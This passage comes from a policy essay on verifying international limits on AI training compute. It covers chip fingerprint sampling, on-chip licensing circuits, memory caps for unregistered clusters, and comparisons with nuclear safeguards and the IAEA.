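2. The developer keeps the saved weights and a record of the training data. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints.
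3. Inspectors choose chips at random, and the developer has to show which declared training run produced each fingerprint.
4. To check an answer, both sides rerun a short stretch of the training on a computer that they both trust and compare the result.

A fingerprint that matches no declared run is evidence of a secret one. Large runs are hard to hide from this kind of sampling because they occupy many chips for a long time. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 290,000 H100-days, which is 0.8 percent of what a site with 100,000 H100s can do in a year. By the same formula as before, inspectors who checked about 290 randomly chosen chip-days would have a 90 percent chance of catching it. The shared computer serves the same purpose as the soft cover over the warheads, since it lets inspectors confirm a claim without taking the weights away.

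The arithmetic assumes that the fingerprints are genuine, but the methods for ensuring this aren't ready. Shavit describes provably secure and efficient versions of the protocol as future work. The protected mode on H100s, which might be used to verify the software, covers single chips, but large training runs use thousands together.

A much cruder fallback, suggested by Barnett, would be for rival states to switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. Inspectors would need only a power meter, but the owners would lose all the useful work the chips were doing.

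### Seals inside the chip

An IAEA seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, but doesn't stop them from opening it. The taxonomy recommends the same standard for chips, because an owner with unlimited time and a laboratory can probably defeat any lock on a chip.

One design scatters thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each has an allowance of computing that runs down with use, and stops the part it guards unless a new licence arrives. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 such circuits take up

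10,000 × 40,000 ÷ (80 × 10^9) = 0.5 percent

of an H100. The taxonomy doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure between the AI chip and everything else. It would count the chip's operations and wipe its own keys if anyone broke in. This concentrates the defence in one place, but all the chip's traffic has to pass through it, and nobody has published an estimate of how much that would slow the chip.

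How well such features would work depends on who attacks them. A company trying to avoid a licence fee will mostly use software tricks, which existing protections can make difficult. A state can cut circuits open in a laboratory, but doing this to each of thousands of chips is implausibly expensive, and an inspector could see some of the damage. The taxonomy describes a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacturing as more dangerous, because every chip in the production run would have it.

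Developers have yet to build a working prototype of an on-chip meter. The usual estimate is 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough chips have the feature. Fast depreciation helps here. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made before the change will provide only

1 ÷ 2.5^4 ≈ 2.6 percent

of the total after four years. Nuclear inspectors never had this advantage. The benefit disappears if a large manufacturer, such as a Chinese one, leaves the feature out.

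Unlike a seal, an off-switch would let whoever issued the chips' licences stop another country's data centers. The IAEA can report a reactor but can't shut it down remotely. In 1946 the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to one of the studies Hatz reviews, it looked like a way to preserve American dominance. A switch under American control would invite the same objection. Some designers propose that a majority of governments approve each licence, but no one has worked out the details.

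### Limits on memory for unregistered clusters

Any register of chips needs a size threshold below which owners don't have to register. If the threshold is based only on computing speed, developers could avoid it by training one model on many small groups of chips. Barnett suggests that adding a cap on memory might prevent this, because each group normally has to hold a full copy of the model.

Training takes more memory than running the model does, because the software stores running averages for every weight. Assume 12 bytes per weight in total, and suppose the rule exempts clusters with up to 1.28 terabytes of memory on their AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. The largest model that one exempt group could train on its own chips is then

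1.28 × 10^12 ÷ 12 ≈ 107 billion weights.

Covenant-72B would fit under this limit, but a model with a trillion weights would need about nine times as much memory. Its developers could split each copy among several groups, though this would increase traffic between them. They could also keep some of the numbers in the servers' ordinary memory, which would be slower, so a serious rule would have to count that memory too.

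The memory cap can make it harder to train a large model on unregistered chips, but it would do little to stop anyone from running a copied one. A finished model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits into the same 1.28 terabytes.

### Whether there is still time

In August 2026 Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI before they decide to do so. The agreement he has in mind would ban training above a compute threshold and move all sizeable groups of chips into monitored data centers. He lists 15 developments that could defeat it and considers several almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A fixed threshold would therefore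 go out of date even sooner than in the earlier examples, which assumed a twofold fall.

He therefore thinks such an agreement would also have to restrict some research, and suggests regularly interviewing researchers about their work. The nuclear precedents for controlling ideas, such as Szilárd's secrecy campaign, are discouraging.

The taxonomy gives a similar warning based on a comparison of schedules. Features in chips would take roughly six to eight years to develop and spread. Chip-making might stay concentrated enough for governments to insist on these features until about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one. Work that began in 2026 could therefore finish too late or with only a few years to spare. These dates are judgments. Barnett says that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, which is why he wants governments to act early, but this also makes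 the warning hard to refute and hard to schedule a policy around.

How much the deadline matters depends on the goal. Barnett wants to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, so a single hidden cluster could mean failure. A government that wants to slow smuggling or keep a lead over a rival can use an incomplete register this year and a better one later. Barnett acknowledges that his measures are less useful to governments that accept lower assurance.

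The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller rejects the whole approach. According to the taxonomy, he argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. He is surely right about small amounts of compute. Gaming cards can already run useful models, and an inspectorate that tried to track every card would fail. His argument is weaker against controls on large amounts, because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. Nuclear safeguards don't cover everything either. States don't have to declare uranium mines and mills as facilities under the standard agreement, because inspectors concentrate on later stages. Chip controls can similarly concentrate on large amounts of compute, although algorithmic progress keeps reducing the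 amount that counts as large.

### Analogies that fail and lines that move

Hatz argues that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful in itself. The shift from inspecting software to counting chips came about partly in this way. But people can learn from a failed comparison only if it leads them to a specific difference. The slogan "chips are the new uranium" doesn't do this, while asking what a seal would do on a chip quickly raises the problem of an owner who could defeat the seal in a laboratory.

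Most proliferation crises have been disputes over where peaceful nuclear use ends and dangerous use begins, according to the IAEA historian Röhrlich in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Critics of the analogy often say that nuclear technology has a clear line between the two and that AI has none, but Röhrlich writes that people settle such thresholds through political, legal and technical negotiation rather than finding them in the technology. States then adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. Before the 1990s, for example, inspectors had no authority to look for secret plants.

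Her point answers the objection that officials choose compute thresholds. These thresholds are still less informative than nuclear ones because no fixed amount of compute makes a model dangerous, so negotiators will have to revise them more often.

To make revision easier, a chip agreement could put its thresholds and the list of chips it covers in an annex that members can amend by vote. Baker found that the IAEA quickly adopted changes that needed only a majority vote, such as the use of new equipment at inspections. Changes that each state had to ratify took years longer, and many states still haven't accepted the additional protocol.
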